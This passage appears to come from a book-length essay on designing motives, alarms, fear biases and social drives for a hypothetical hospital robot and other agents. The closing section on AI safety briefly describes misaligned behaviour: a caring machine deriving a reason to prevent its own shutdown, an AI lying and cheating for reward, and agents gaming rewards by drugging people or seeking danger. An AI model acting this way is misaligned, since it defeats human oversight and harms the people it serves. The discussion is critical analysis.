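Suppose missing a hazard is 40 times as bad as an interruption. An alarm should then interrupt the robot if its chance of being real is above 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, so an alarm with a 5 per cent chance should pass but one with a 2 per cent chance should not. The designer calculates this threshold in advance, so the robot only has to compare it with the alarm's probability.

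Such low percentages are realistic even for a fairly good detector. A detector might catch 90 per cent of real hazards and go off in 5 per cent of harmless moments. In an ordinary corridor, where one moment in a thousand is hazardous, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. In a lift lobby, where three in a thousand are hazardous, about 5 per cent are real. The same signal should therefore interrupt the robot in the lobby but not in the corridor.

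The calculation assumes that stopping prevents the harm. If stopping works only half the time, the 5 per cent alarm is worth 1, just enough to justify stopping. The calculation also puts injuries and delays on a single scale, and Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that an agent can always do this. They gave the example of two goals, one good for your health and the other good for your relations with other people, that have no common measure. A filter can avoid some of these comparisons by using different rules for different concerns. For instance, the designer might let through every warning of contact with a person and apply the calculation only to damage and delay.

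### Alarms that grow toward a deadline

Many concerns become urgent gradually. Norman and Long (1995), in *Alarms*, designed a filter for such concerns and tested it on a simulated agent that manages a warehouse. Their agent can generate far more goals than it has time to plan for, so it attaches an alarm to each one. The alarm's intensity changes over time, and the agent doesn't think about the goal until the intensity reaches a threshold.

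To set an alarm, the agent estimates the deadline, how long the job will take, and the earliest time it makes sense to start. The alarm's intensity rises linearly from that earliest time until the last moment the agent could start and still meet the deadline. The maximum intensity depends on how important the goal is.

The hospital robot might have to deliver blood samples by 15:00. The trip takes 10 minutes, so the alarm should reach its maximum at 14:50. The samples won't be ready before 14:20. If the alarm's intensity rises from 2 to 8 over those 30 minutes, or 0.2 a minute, a robot with a threshold of 5 starts to think about the samples at 14:35. If the robot is busier and its threshold is 7, it starts at 14:45, and if the threshold is 9, the alarm never interrupts it.

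Other events can change when the alarm goes off. The alarm becomes more intense while a sudden danger or opportunity lasts. If the robot has already committed the next ten minutes to another job, it uses the intensity the alarm will have in ten minutes, so the alarm goes off earlier. Once the robot takes up the goal, the intensity drops and then builds up again, so the robot checks on the goal later without thinking about it constantly. Some goals, such as restocking a product every Thursday, come back automatically.

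In Norman and Long's worked example, a customer arrives early, at time 20. The alarm for that customer's order jumps above the threshold, and the agent starts working on the order. The threshold then rises because the agent is busy. The alarm for restocking the warehouse reaches its maximum around time 35 but doesn't go off until time 50, after the agent has finished the order and the threshold has fallen. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) follows the mechanism through a simulated day. The threshold was 5 at six in the morning, peaked at 7.5 at eleven, and had fallen to 2.5 by four the next morning.

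These simulations show that the mechanism can postpone a less urgent goal and return to it later. The 1995 paper doesn't compare the agent with one that uses a simple queue or a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how much the alarms help. The alarms also depend on the agent's estimates, and Norman and Long acknowledge that an agent may start a job too late if it underestimates how long the job will take.

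### Feelings as a source of salience

Concerns can also compete with one another for attention, without a common threshold. LIDA, a design for a complete artificial mind by the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his colleagues, takes this approach. As Franklin explains in *LIDA*, memories, perceptions and possible actions combine in too many ways for an agent to consider them all, so it must pick out the most salient part of its situation before choosing what to do.

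Several times a second, LIDA interprets what it senses, lets items compete for attention, broadcasts the winner to the rest of the system, and selects an action. Feelings raise the salience of some items, which makes them more likely to win. If a robot's route has a salience of 4 and its motor temperature normally has a salience of 1, a feeling of heat that adds 5 raises the motor temperature to 6, so it wins. McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) make feelings, including emotions, the basis of all LIDA's motivation, from alarms to deliberate planning.

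With competition, the designer doesn't have to set a threshold for every situation. In a quiet corridor, a slightly warm motor can get the agent's attention because nothing else is competing for it. But a shouting visitor can draw attention away from a dangerously hot motor. This is one reason to include alarms that trigger a quick reaction before the competition finishes. LIDA also relies on global broadcast, which Borotschnig left out of his controller to make consciousness less likely. A designer who worries about suffering may therefore prefer a filter.

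### Artificial hormones

It can be useful for a feeling to outlast its cause, as when an animal stays alert after a predator disappears from view. The roboticists Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero described small Lego robots with a similarly lasting response in a paper for *Agents that Want and Like* (2005), the proceedings of a British AISB symposium. Each robot has a "hormone", a number that builds up in response to an event and fades slowly. The hormone changes what the robot perceives but not the rule that chooses its actions.

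The basic robot had to maintain its energy and temperature in an arena one metre square, with dark patches on the floor for food and bright patches for heat. It managed well alone but struggled when a second robot competed for the same patches. It sometimes kept using the nearest resource until it ran out of the other, and the second robot could push it off a patch.

The researchers added a hormone that rose when the robot was close to "death" or saw its competitor. As the hormone rose, the robot gave less weight to nearby food and heat and more to its actual needs. When it faced the competitor and was in no danger, the hormone also blocked the signal from its bumpers, so it pushed the other robot instead of backing away. In 16 runs of about five minutes each, the robot with the hormone again switched between food and heat in a way that kept it alive. It also left its patch when the competitor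 approached and went straight toward it. It then pushed the competitor if its own condition was good, and avoided it otherwise. The researchers note that an observer might call this behavior aggression and fear, although neither was written into the program.

In the second experiment, a "predator" robot chased the first robot and damaged it by bumping into it, and the prey could recover in a nest. The prey's sensor pointed forward and rarely picked up the predator, so each sighting released a hormone that made the prey perceive itself as more damaged than it was:

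perceived damage = actual damage + 0.005 × hormone level

Damage runs from 0 to 1 and the hormone from 0 to 100, so the hormone at its maximum made an unharmed robot react as if it were half destroyed. The hormone level fell by 2 per cent at every step, so it halved in about 34 steps, or nine seconds.

Over another 16 runs, the prey robot with the hormone spent significantly more time looking for the nest and recovering there. It also interrupted feeding and warming up significantly more often, before it had met those needs. Avila-García and Cañamero report that it was better overall at keeping its needs within safe limits. The extra interruptions were worthwhile in an arena where a predator was always present, but in a safer one they might just have left the robot hungry. The researchers had set the hormone's rates for this arena by trial and error.

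A hospital robot could use the same mechanism to stay cautious for a minute after a near-collision. It is safer to store the hormone's adjustment separately than to let it overwrite the sensor readings. A robot whose bumpers stop registering contact when someone is in its way would be dangerous on a ward, and an engineer investigating a breakdown needs to know how hot the motor really was.

### Cues that keep capturing attention

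A cue can keep attracting people's attention long after it stops being useful. Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis demonstrated this in *Value-driven attentional capture* (2011). Volunteers first searched for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and reported which way a line inside it pointed. Correct answers earned a few cents, and one of the two colours usually paid more. After about a thousand trials, the payments stopped. The volunteers then had to find the odd shape out, such as a diamond among circles, and could ignore colour.

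On half of these trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. The volunteers took longer to answer when the colour that had paid well was present, even though it no longer mattered. The delay was only one or two hundredths of a second, on answers that took about two thirds of a second. In a later study, Anderson and Yantis found that the effect could last more than six months.

Money may not fully explain the effect. In 2016, Li Sha and Yuhong Jiang pointed out that the volunteers had also spent the training looking for those colours, and found that colours people had searched for without payment could slow them down too. Anderson and Halpern replied with an experiment in which a highly rewarded colour caused more delay than one with a small reward, so reward seems to add to the effect of practice. Either way, the colours continued to capture attention even after the volunteers knew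 they were irrelevant.

The hospital robot would have the same weakness if it used learned values to set insistence. After the hospital moves the charger, the old blue light may still interrupt the planner every time the robot goes by, and this could continue for many passes if the robot learns slowly. Each distraction is minor, but they could add up because a building has many lights, signs and sounds that used to mean something.

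### Returning to the same concern

An overloaded agent can also lose control of its attention when a concern it has already considered and set aside keeps returning. Beaudoin called this perturbance in his 1994 doctoral thesis. Beaudoin and colleagues describe it as a state in which an insistent motive keeps distracting or influencing an agent's thinking, and would do so even if the agent tried to prevent it. A single concern is enough to cause perturbance, unlike the "thrashing" to which Sloman compared emotion.

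Beaudoin and colleagues' main examples are grief and the early, obsessive stage of romantic love. Both can last for weeks or months, which doesn't fit theories that treat emotions as brief. Someone in love might decide not to think about the other person until the evening, yet keep doing so. In this explanation, people in love build up a large structure of motives concerning one person, and grief is the slow process of taking such a structure apart. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on personal accounts, including one case study of grief, and on an argument about how minds with filters would behave. Beaudoin and colleagues themselves prioritize explaining what minds can do over making predictions.

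The hospital robot could have a simple version of the problem. Suppose its battery is low, the only charger is behind a locked door, and its planner has correctly concluded that it can do nothing for half an hour. The filter works as intended, but the charging motive's insistence depends only on the battery level and not on what the planner has decided, so the motive keeps interrupting every ten seconds. If each interruption takes two seconds, the robot loses a fifth of its thinking time. As the battery runs down, the interruptions may come every four seconds and take up half of it.

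Simon had noticed a worse case, in which a persistent signal also interrupts the response to itself. For example, a motor alarm might make the robot look for a place to pull over, then go off again before the robot finds one, forcing it to start over. Beaudoin and colleagues add that a motive can interfere without interrupting, for example by using up some of the agent's capacity or making it think more slowly and cautiously. Counting only interruptions would miss this kind of interference.

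### Outsiders who learn to trigger alarms

Because the filter relies on crude signs, people can learn to produce them. A visitor who discovers that the robot stops whenever someone steps in front of it can block its path to get to the lift first. The designer can't just remove the reaction, because sometimes the robot really is about to hit someone.

Repeated false alarms also make real ones less credible. Suppose 5 of every 100 alarms from a detector are real. If pranksters add another 200, only 5 in 300 are real. Under the cost rule each alarm is now worth 0.67, so the robot should ignore them all, including the five real ones. An outsider can therefore use false alarms to waste the robot's time and then to leave it unprotected.

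Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that people exploit one another's attention in a similar way. They think making a potential mate unable to stop thinking about you is an advantage, because whatever controls a person's thinking tends to control the person. This is speculation about evolution, but the principle applies to machines, because the more completely an alarm takes over an agent, the more someone gains by learning to set it off.

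### Remedies and their costs

The designer can raise the threshold when an interruption would be more disruptive. If the robot is halfway into a lift and the doors are closing, stopping to check something might rate 3 for disruption instead of 1, so an alarm rated 2 for importance should wait. But the threshold should depend on how disruptive the interruption would be, not just on how many jobs the robot has. If it rises with workload alone, as in Norman and Long's agent, twenty trivial errands could make the robot ignore a serious hazard.

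A high threshold also limits what the robot learns. Simon argued that motives affect learning mainly by directing attention. A hungry rat can learn where in a maze it will get a shock, but he predicted that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and would learn less about the shocks. A robot that blocks an alarm doesn't find out whether it was real. The designer could have the robot check, at quiet times, one in fifty of the alarms it would otherwise block. Some checks would be wasted, but they would keep the robot's estimates accurate.

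Habituation, in which an agent responds less and less to a signal that turns out to be harmless, would deal with the old blue light, but it is risky when the danger is rare. Suppose the robot cuts an alarm's worth by a fifth after each false alarm. An alarm that starts at 2 drops to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and then 0.82, so the robot ignores it after four false alarms. If the alarm is real 5 per cent of the time, the first four will all be false 81 per cent of the time, so the robot will usually be ignoring the alarm before the first real danger. It would take 59 false alarms in a row to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 5 per cent.

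Hospital staff already have this problem. In *Alarm Fatigue* (2013), Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk cite research in which between 72 and 99 per cent of medical equipment alarms were false, and describe how nurses become desensitised to the alarms.

To stop one concern from interrupting constantly, the designer can use Norman and Long's method of lowering an alarm's intensity once the planner has dealt with it. If the planner decides that charging must wait half an hour, the charging alarm stays quiet for about that long. But a motor that was only warm when the robot checked it can be close to damage a minute later, so a quieted alarm should be able to sound early if the situation changes, for example if the motor's temperature rises by another 3 °C or someone unlocks the door to the charger.

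The agent also needs a rule for what to do after an interruption. *Improved animal like maintenance of homeostatic goals via flexible latching* examines this for agents that store more energy than they currently need. A latch keeps such an agent at one activity until it has built up a reserve, so that it doesn't switch back and forth between needs. A flexible latch lets it reconsider if something interrupts it partway. For example, a robot charging to 80 per cent that is called away at 70 needn't go straight back to finish. But if the robot reconsiders after every small disturbance, it loses the persistence the latch provides.

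Practice can make some interrupts unnecessary. Simon described a beginner on a bicycle who keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road. He wrote that with experience the two tasks merge into the single task of carrying on the conversation while keeping one's balance. The hospital robot could similarly learn to plan a slower approach to the lift lobby, so that fewer alarms go off there. Its planner would then have more to work out for every route, and the robot would again depend on its alarms in an unfamiliar building.

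## Tilting the choice of action

When the robot reaches the lift lobby, it still has to choose whether to roll forward, slow down or wait, however well it planned its approach. The negative value it has learned for the lobby can bias this choice without the robot calculating any consequences.

Psychologists call such an effect a Pavlovian bias, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at signals that food was coming. A Pavlovian response depends on what an animal expects to happen, while an instrumental response depends on what it has learned its own actions achieve. Animals tend to approach and act when they expect a reward, and to hold still when they expect harm, at least while the danger is some way off. The two kinds of learning usually favour the same action, so experimenters need tasks where they favour different ones to see the bias.

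### The go/no-go experiment

*Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012) tested how 47 adults learned when to act and when to hold back. Each trial began with one of four abstract pictures. A circle then appeared on one side of the screen, and the volunteer either pressed the button for that side ("go") or did nothing ("no-go"). For two of the pictures, the correct choice won £1 on 80 per cent of trials, and the wrong choice won it on 20 per cent. For the other two, the correct choice avoided a £1 loss on 80 per cent of trials, and the wrong choice avoided it on 20 per cent. In each pair, go was correct for one picture and no-go for the other. The volunteers had 60 trials with each picture to learn the correct choice.

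On the whole, they learned as well from losses as from wins. But they were better at pressing the button to win money than to avoid losing it, and better at holding still to avoid a loss than to win. Only 26 of the 47 chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time with every picture in the second half of the experiment. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, a later drug study with the same four conditions, shows how large the differences can be. These are the success rates of the volunteers who took a placebo:

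| Correct choice | To win money | To avoid losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 95.5% | 77.6% |
| Hold still | 53.6% | 85.6% |

Someone who guessed would score about 50 per cent, so on average these volunteers hardly learned to hold still for a reward.

Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models of their own volunteers' choices. The one that fitted best gives the two options these scores:

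score of going = Q(go) + b + πV

score of not going = Q(no-go)

Q is the learned value of each action, and b is a constant tendency to press the button, which most people seem to have. V is the learned value of the picture, whatever the volunteer does, and π is the weight of the Pavlovian bias. The volunteer is more likely to choose the option with the higher score. A model in which people simply felt gains more or less strongly than losses fitted the data less well.

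The formula also explains why holding still for money is hard. Each time a volunteer succeeds, the picture becomes a better predictor of money, so V rises and the urge to press the button grows.

The bias doesn't appear in every task. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* reports that rewards and punishments had very similar effects when people had to stop one action and switch to another. Trials in that experiment didn't begin with a separate cue showing what was at stake, which may be why the results differed. The hospital robot gets such a cue because it sees the corner before it has to act.

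### Stopping at the corner, and freezing there

For the robot, the designer can leave out b. Suppose moving on is worth 1.0, stopping is worth 0.6, and the bias has a weight of 0.3. After one near-collision the blind corner near the laboratory has a value of −2, so the score of moving on is

1.0 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.4

Stopping scores 0.6, so the robot stops, without having predicted who might come round the corner. If it chose by a probabilistic rule like the volunteers', with a typical setting, the bias would raise the chance of stopping from 12 to 73 per cent.

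Two more near-collisions bring the corner's value down to −3.5. Then a fire breaks out in the corridor behind the robot, and stopping is worth only 0.2. The score of moving on is now

1.0 + 0.3 × (−3.5) = −0.05

The robot freezes between the corner and the fire. Its own estimates correctly favoured moving on by 0.8 points, but the bias outweighed them because V measures how bad the corner is, not how bad the alternative is. With these numbers, only a weight between 0.20 and about 0.23 would have made the robot both stop at the corner on the ordinary day and leave during the fire, and the designer could hardly have known that range in advance.

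She may also be counting the same danger twice. If the robot learned the 1.0 from experience, that figure already includes some of the penalty for near-collisions, and the bias subtracts for them again.

### Animals that lose food by reaching for it

Animals make comparable mistakes. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) presents a model to explain them. Pigeons start to peck a key that lights up whenever food is on its way, even though the food comes whether they peck or not. When Williams and Williams (1969) withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked, the pigeons pecked less often but didn't stop, so they kept losing food. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described animals that learned to drop an object down a chute for food, then gradually became unable to let go of it.

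In the model, a weight ω (omega) divides control between the Pavlovian urge and what the pigeon has learned about its actions. Holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. The urge to peck equals v, the value of the lit key, which is the share of trials that end in food. The scores then come down to

- holding back: (1 − ω) × 1
- pecking: ω × v

When ω is ⅔ and v is ½, both scores are ⅓, so the simulated pigeon pecks half the time and loses half its food. It can't settle at a lower rate of pecking, because getting more food would make the key more attractive. When ω is 0.2, the pigeon nearly always holds back, and when ω is 0.8, it holds back on only about 40 per cent of trials.

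Dayan and colleagues also simulated an agent in a maze, on its way to food, that sees a light it associates with food somewhere else. When ω is large, the light draws the agent in from almost anywhere. At middling values, the outcome depends on where the agent starts. They compare this to the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food behind a fence. A dog released at a distance ran round the fence, but one released close to the food ran straight towards it and got stuck at the fence.

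On their account, the Pavlovian system has the same goal as the dog's more flexible learning but very few actions for pursuing it, mainly approach and withdrawal. A designer therefore can't prevent clashes between the drives and the planner just by giving them the same goals. Dayan and colleagues expected explicit planning to resist these urges better than habit does, because a planner can foresee the lost food, but they offered this as a prediction to test.

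Most of these cases involve food, and Dayan and colleagues found few experiments that set fear against a learned action. Fear is harder to study this way partly because a frightened animal may withdraw, freeze or attack. They mention a report of squirrel monkeys that bit their leash more when experimenters punished them for biting it. A designer has to decide which of these reactions her robot's fear will promote, and any choice will be wrong in some situations. For example, if fear made the robot back away from the corner instead of freezing, it would back into the fire.

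### Fear while the agent is still learning

A fear bias is most useful before the agent's own estimates are reliable. An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it, often many times.

An agent may also forget what it has learned about disasters. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe this problem in agents that learn with neural networks. As such an agent gets better at avoiding disasters, disasters make up less of its training experience. Eventually its network no longer represents them as bad, and the agent causes one again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the agent forgets that too.

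Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which trains on a permanent store of examples. Half of each batch comes from the last few moments before past disasters and half from safe moments. The fear model estimates the chance of a disaster within a set number of steps, and the agent receives a penalty equal to that chance multiplied by a "fear factor". In a simple game where points increase toward the top of a hill and the player can fall off the edge, standard agents kept falling off, while every agent with a fear model had stopped within 14 runs. The warning has to come early enough to be useful. When Lipton and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, a fear model that looked five steps ahead sometimes predicted disaster only once the pole was bound to fall, so they extended it to 20 steps.

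They also proved a limit on how much the fear can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best behaviour enters the danger zone a fraction ε of the time, a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most the fear factor times ε. With a fear factor of 0.5 and an ε of 2 per cent, that is 0.01. But a hospital robot passes close to people all day. If its designer counted those moments as dangerous and they took up 40 per cent of its time, the limit with the same fear factor would be 0.2, a fifth of the highest possible reward.

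Lipton's fear changes the reward the agent learns from, and so becomes part of its learned values, whereas a Pavlovian bias acts on each choice separately. It also needs disasters to learn from. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, got round that by taking the fear from people. Four experienced drivers steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When a person is frightened, the body diverts blood away from the extremities and the pulse signal in the finger narrows, in one recording well before the driver hit a wall. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict this signal from the view through the windscreen, and used the prediction as a second reward:

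total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

With a suitable λ (lambda), a simulated self-driving car learned three driving tasks faster than with either reward alone, and had fewer collisions while learning. The method provides a warning signal at every moment, not only after a crash. However, the signal is based on whatever people fear. A driver's pulse reflects danger to the driver, so it may be a poor guide to what endangers a patient with a drip stand.

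Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, returned to a bias that acts directly on choices. An ordinary learner adds rewards and punishments into a single total, so later gains can offset early injuries, but an agent might not survive the injuries to collect those gains. Their agent therefore has a separate memory for punishment alone, which rewards cannot erase and which biases the agent toward withdrawing. A weight ω again divides control between this bias and the ordinary learned values.

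They tested the agent in small simulated mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went astray. Over 1,000 attempts, an agent with a fixed ω of 0.5 accumulated less pain than one without fear but took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because each attempt ended only at the goal and the agent was too fearful to find it efficiently.

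In another maze, one side held a reward of 0.1, and the other held a reward of 1 behind a painful patch that subtracted at least 0.5. Allowing for the delay, the larger reward was slightly better. Agents with a strong fixed bias went for the small one, so they never learned much about the path to the large one.

Mahajan and colleagues make ω rise and fall with the agent's uncertainty, which is estimated by a running average of the size of its recent prediction errors. In the first maze, this agent was almost as safe as the one with a fixed ω of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps.

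For the hospital robot, a simple version would set the weight of the bias to 0.1 times the size of the latest prediction error. The first near-collision at the corner produced an error of 4, so the weight is 0.4, the bias is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, and the robot stops. By the third near-collision, the error is only 1, so the weight falls to 0.1 and the bias is 0.1 × (−3.5) = −0.35. Moving on then scores 0.65, and the robot goes ahead, including when there is a fire behind it. On an ordinary day, this is sensible only if the robot's estimate for moving on already accounts for the near-collisions. A fire may also cause new prediction errors, and an error of 3 would raise the weight back to 0.3 and make the robot stop again.

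The simulations make the method look somewhat better than it is. Mahajan and colleagues tuned the settings of the flexible bias for each maze, and claim only that some settings work. They also trained the agents beforehand, in the same maze, on which moves led away from pain. A robot in an unfamiliar building would not have that advantage. The memory of punishment, however, started empty, so it could not protect the agent from its first injury. Mahajan and colleagues also don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary, since an ordinary learner that is more sensitive to punishment might behave in much the same way.

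Their test on people is suggestive at best. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers met jellyfish of four colours and had to either touch each one or pull back to avoid an electric shock. For two of the colours, the volunteers' actions made no difference in the first half of the experiment. Direct measures of the bias gave no statistically significant result, though a model with a flexible bias fit the choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed bias. However, uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so the volunteers' fear might have faded just with time. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include cues that become less certain.

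*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) proposes that cues in a vehicle's surroundings, such as features of radio signals, should similarly bias its choices. It describes the interaction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning as still unclear.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to prevent even the first injury by giving the agent examples of danger. They used 38 short image sequences that approached a fatal area and 38 that didn't. The agent then lost reward whenever its last three views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. In a simulated street where episodes lasted at most 150 steps, agents with a moderate fear threshold survived 135 steps on average, compared with 115 for agents without fear. This is weak evidence that the fear was useful, because both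 groups almost never reached the goal.

A cruder fear made things worse, because a fear that never subsides can give an agent a reason to seek out what it fears. When Sanchez and colleagues trained the fear on single images, the agent lost a little reward at nearly every step and survived only 61 steps. Like Liu and colleagues' energy-only agent, it lost less reward by ending the episode, which here meant walking into the danger.

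### Soft biases and hard prohibitions

The methods described so far penalise an action but leave the agent free to take it. A designer can instead forbid the action. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) makes a similar distinction within the theory of safe exploration. In some of that work, the agent must obey a constraint while maximising reward. In the rest, reward is the only objective, and safety matters because an agent that destroys itself can earn no further reward.

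*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires that every policy the agent tries during learning be safe, not only the final one. Halting the experiment just before an accident doesn't make a policy safe. A robot rolling quickly down a ramp ten centimetres from a patient hasn't touched anyone yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A rule against contact therefore also has to rule out situations where contact has become unavoidable.

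One way to enforce such a rule is to change which movements the agent can make. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that converts each command into a movement that satisfies the constraint. Roughly, if the robot is at the edge of the permitted distance from a bed and its planner commands a diagonal movement toward the bed, the controller passes on only the sideways part. It does this however much value the planner assigns to the delivery. But the method requires knowing both the constraint and how the robot moves. If heavier carts make the robot slower to brake, the controller may let it get too close.

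The safety guarantee is weaker for an agent that has to learn its limits. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a guarantee for an agent that begins with an estimation phase, during which it may break the limit by a bounded amount each time. Afterwards, every policy it carries out is safe, with a probability that the designer can set close to 1 but not at 1.

A soft bias and a prohibition also fail in different ways. In the corner example, the soft bias is a value of −2 with a bias weight of 0.3, and the prohibition is a rule that the robot must never pass the corner without a clear view.

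| Situation | Soft bias | Hard prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there, and the delivery is ordinary | The robot stops and loses 0.4 | The robot stops and loses 0.4 |
| Nobody is there, and the delivery is urgent, worth 10 | The robot goes and loses nothing | The robot stops and loses 9.4 |
| Someone is there, and the delivery is urgent, worth 10 | The robot goes and may hit them | The robot waits |
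| There is a fire behind the robot | The robot leaves, unless the corner's value has fallen below about −2.7 | The robot stays, whatever the corner's value |

The soft bias fails in the third row because the incentive outweighs it. The bias takes 0.6 off the score of moving on, so any delivery worth more than 1.2 gets the robot past the corner. If the ward staff learn that marking a parcel "urgent" makes the robot faster, they may mark every parcel urgent. Something similar may have happened when Lipton and colleagues tested agents in the submarine game *Seaquest*. Agents with a fear model scored more points than agents without one but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents with a fear model may have been trading lives for points.

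People's fears also give way to incentives, but not completely. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, volunteers gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear, though less often when the reward for approaching was high. Many were still avoiding it at the end of 324 trials in which nothing bad had happened. A soft bias can therefore be too weak when the stakes are high, and can also keep sacrificing small rewards to avoid a danger that has passed.

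With a prohibition, the designer accepts the losses in the second row to avoid the injuries in the third. If she counts an injury as a loss of 1,000, the rule is worth having as long as it prevents at least one injury for every 106 urgent deliveries it blocks unnecessarily. Preventing a scratched door, counted as a loss of 5, would not justify blocking even one such delivery. Prohibitions therefore suit harms that are severe or irreversible and that the robot can detect reliably. Carlsmith's worry about ways around a constraint still applies, since the robot might push a bed that then pushes a person.

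The fourth row is the most worrying because two prohibitions, one against passing the blind corner and one against staying near a fire, can leave the robot with nothing it is allowed to do. Some of the work that *Learning When Not to Learn* reviews assumes that a safe fallback action is always available, but for this robot, stopping is only usually safe. The designer could restrict how the robot moves instead of whether it moves, for example with a fixed limit of 0.2 metres a second wherever it can't see ahead or a person is within a metre. The robot could then creep away from the fire, and even an urgent delivery could not make it hurry past a patient. The soft bias would still be useful where the robot has a clear view but has had trouble before, such as at a doorway that people tend to come through quickly.

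## Building in concern for people

A speed limit near patients stops a hospital robot from hurting them, but it gives the robot no reason to fetch a nurse when a patient is crying. The designer could add a rule for crying and another for patients who have dropped their call button, but there would always be more cases to cover. A social drive, whose reward depends on what other people feel or think, might cover such cases without a rule for each. Some researchers even propose social drives as the main safeguard for machines far more capable than people.

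### Hibbard's case for emotional values

William Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early version of this proposal in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002). He started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He argued that any set of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts, so someone has to judge the hard cases. The laws are no safeguard if the machine judges its own cases, but the complexity of the cases will overwhelm human judges.

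Hibbard regarded legal judgment as a skill that people learn through reinforcement, so he wanted to control what reinforces the machine. First, a fairly simple machine would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its innate emotion, so that people's happiness would reinforce its behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also predict happiness far into the future, so it could accept a child's tears at a vaccination.

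Hibbard saw that rewarding average happiness would be dangerous. If four patients have happiness levels of 8, 7, 6 and −5, the average is 4, and it rises to 7 if the unhappy one dies. He therefore wanted the machine to feel toward people as a mother does toward her children, valuing each one and putting her effort where it is needed. He gave the machine no values in its own interest but expected it to derive some, such as a wish to make better predictions. He thought these would be safe because they served human interests. That conclusion seems hasty, because a machine that expects people to be miserable without it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, derived entirely from its concern for them.

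Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised a 2001 version of the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that if the recogniser learns from pictures of smiling people, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that no person would mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show which category the recogniser has learned. "Happy people" and "things with this arrangement of curves" can sort every training photograph the same way and give different results only when a machine starts making new things to fit the category.

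Hibbard was probably right that a good recogniser would reject the crude smiley face. But the recogniser, like the hospital robot's collision predictor, has to stay accurate when a machine is searching for whatever scores highest. Even with a perfect recogniser, the machine could raise its score by giving people drugs that make them genuinely happy. Hibbard later changed his approach. In *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), the agent builds a model of the world and calculates utility from the model, so it would gain nothing by feeding false images to its own cameras.

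### Four social rewards

Steven Byrnes also wants to make machines safe through the reward function, but he starts from how human brains produce kindness. He assumes that researchers have already built an AI that learns much as the human cortex does, that it lies and cheats whenever this brings reward, and that rival groups are at most a year or two behind. He asks what reward code its programmers should write instead.

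His 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts* sketched a circuit that might do this in people. Like the fixed code that punished the hospital robot for expected collisions, the circuit has to respond to concepts that the brain learns only after birth. In the sketch, a brain learns to recognise its own feelings, using the state of its body as the correct answers to learn from. It then uses some of the same concepts to think about other people's feelings, so the thought of a friend's stubbed toe briefly calls up something like pain. Inborn detectors for cues such as faces and voices help to signal that the thought concerns a person. The circuit then issues a reward or a punishment, depending on whether the brain classes that person as a friend or an enemy.

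A simplified formula for the reward is

r = f × v

where v is how good the other person seems to feel, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, distinguishes four cases:

| | The other person has feelings about anything | The other person has feelings about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
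| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with them |

He thinks each row comes from a single circuit that operates in two kinds of everyday situation. A designer could remove the bottom row by making f always positive. Byrnes favours this, and doesn't think it would make an AI too soft to deal with bullies, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims. His one hesitation is that if an AI understands other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, an AI without any spite may simulate spiteful people badly. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

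He would also leave out love, play, loneliness and the drive to be feared, because he sees no use for them in making AI safe. In later discussion he accepted that leaving them out could be harmful if one AI ended up in charge of everything, since whatever its values lacked might disappear from the future.

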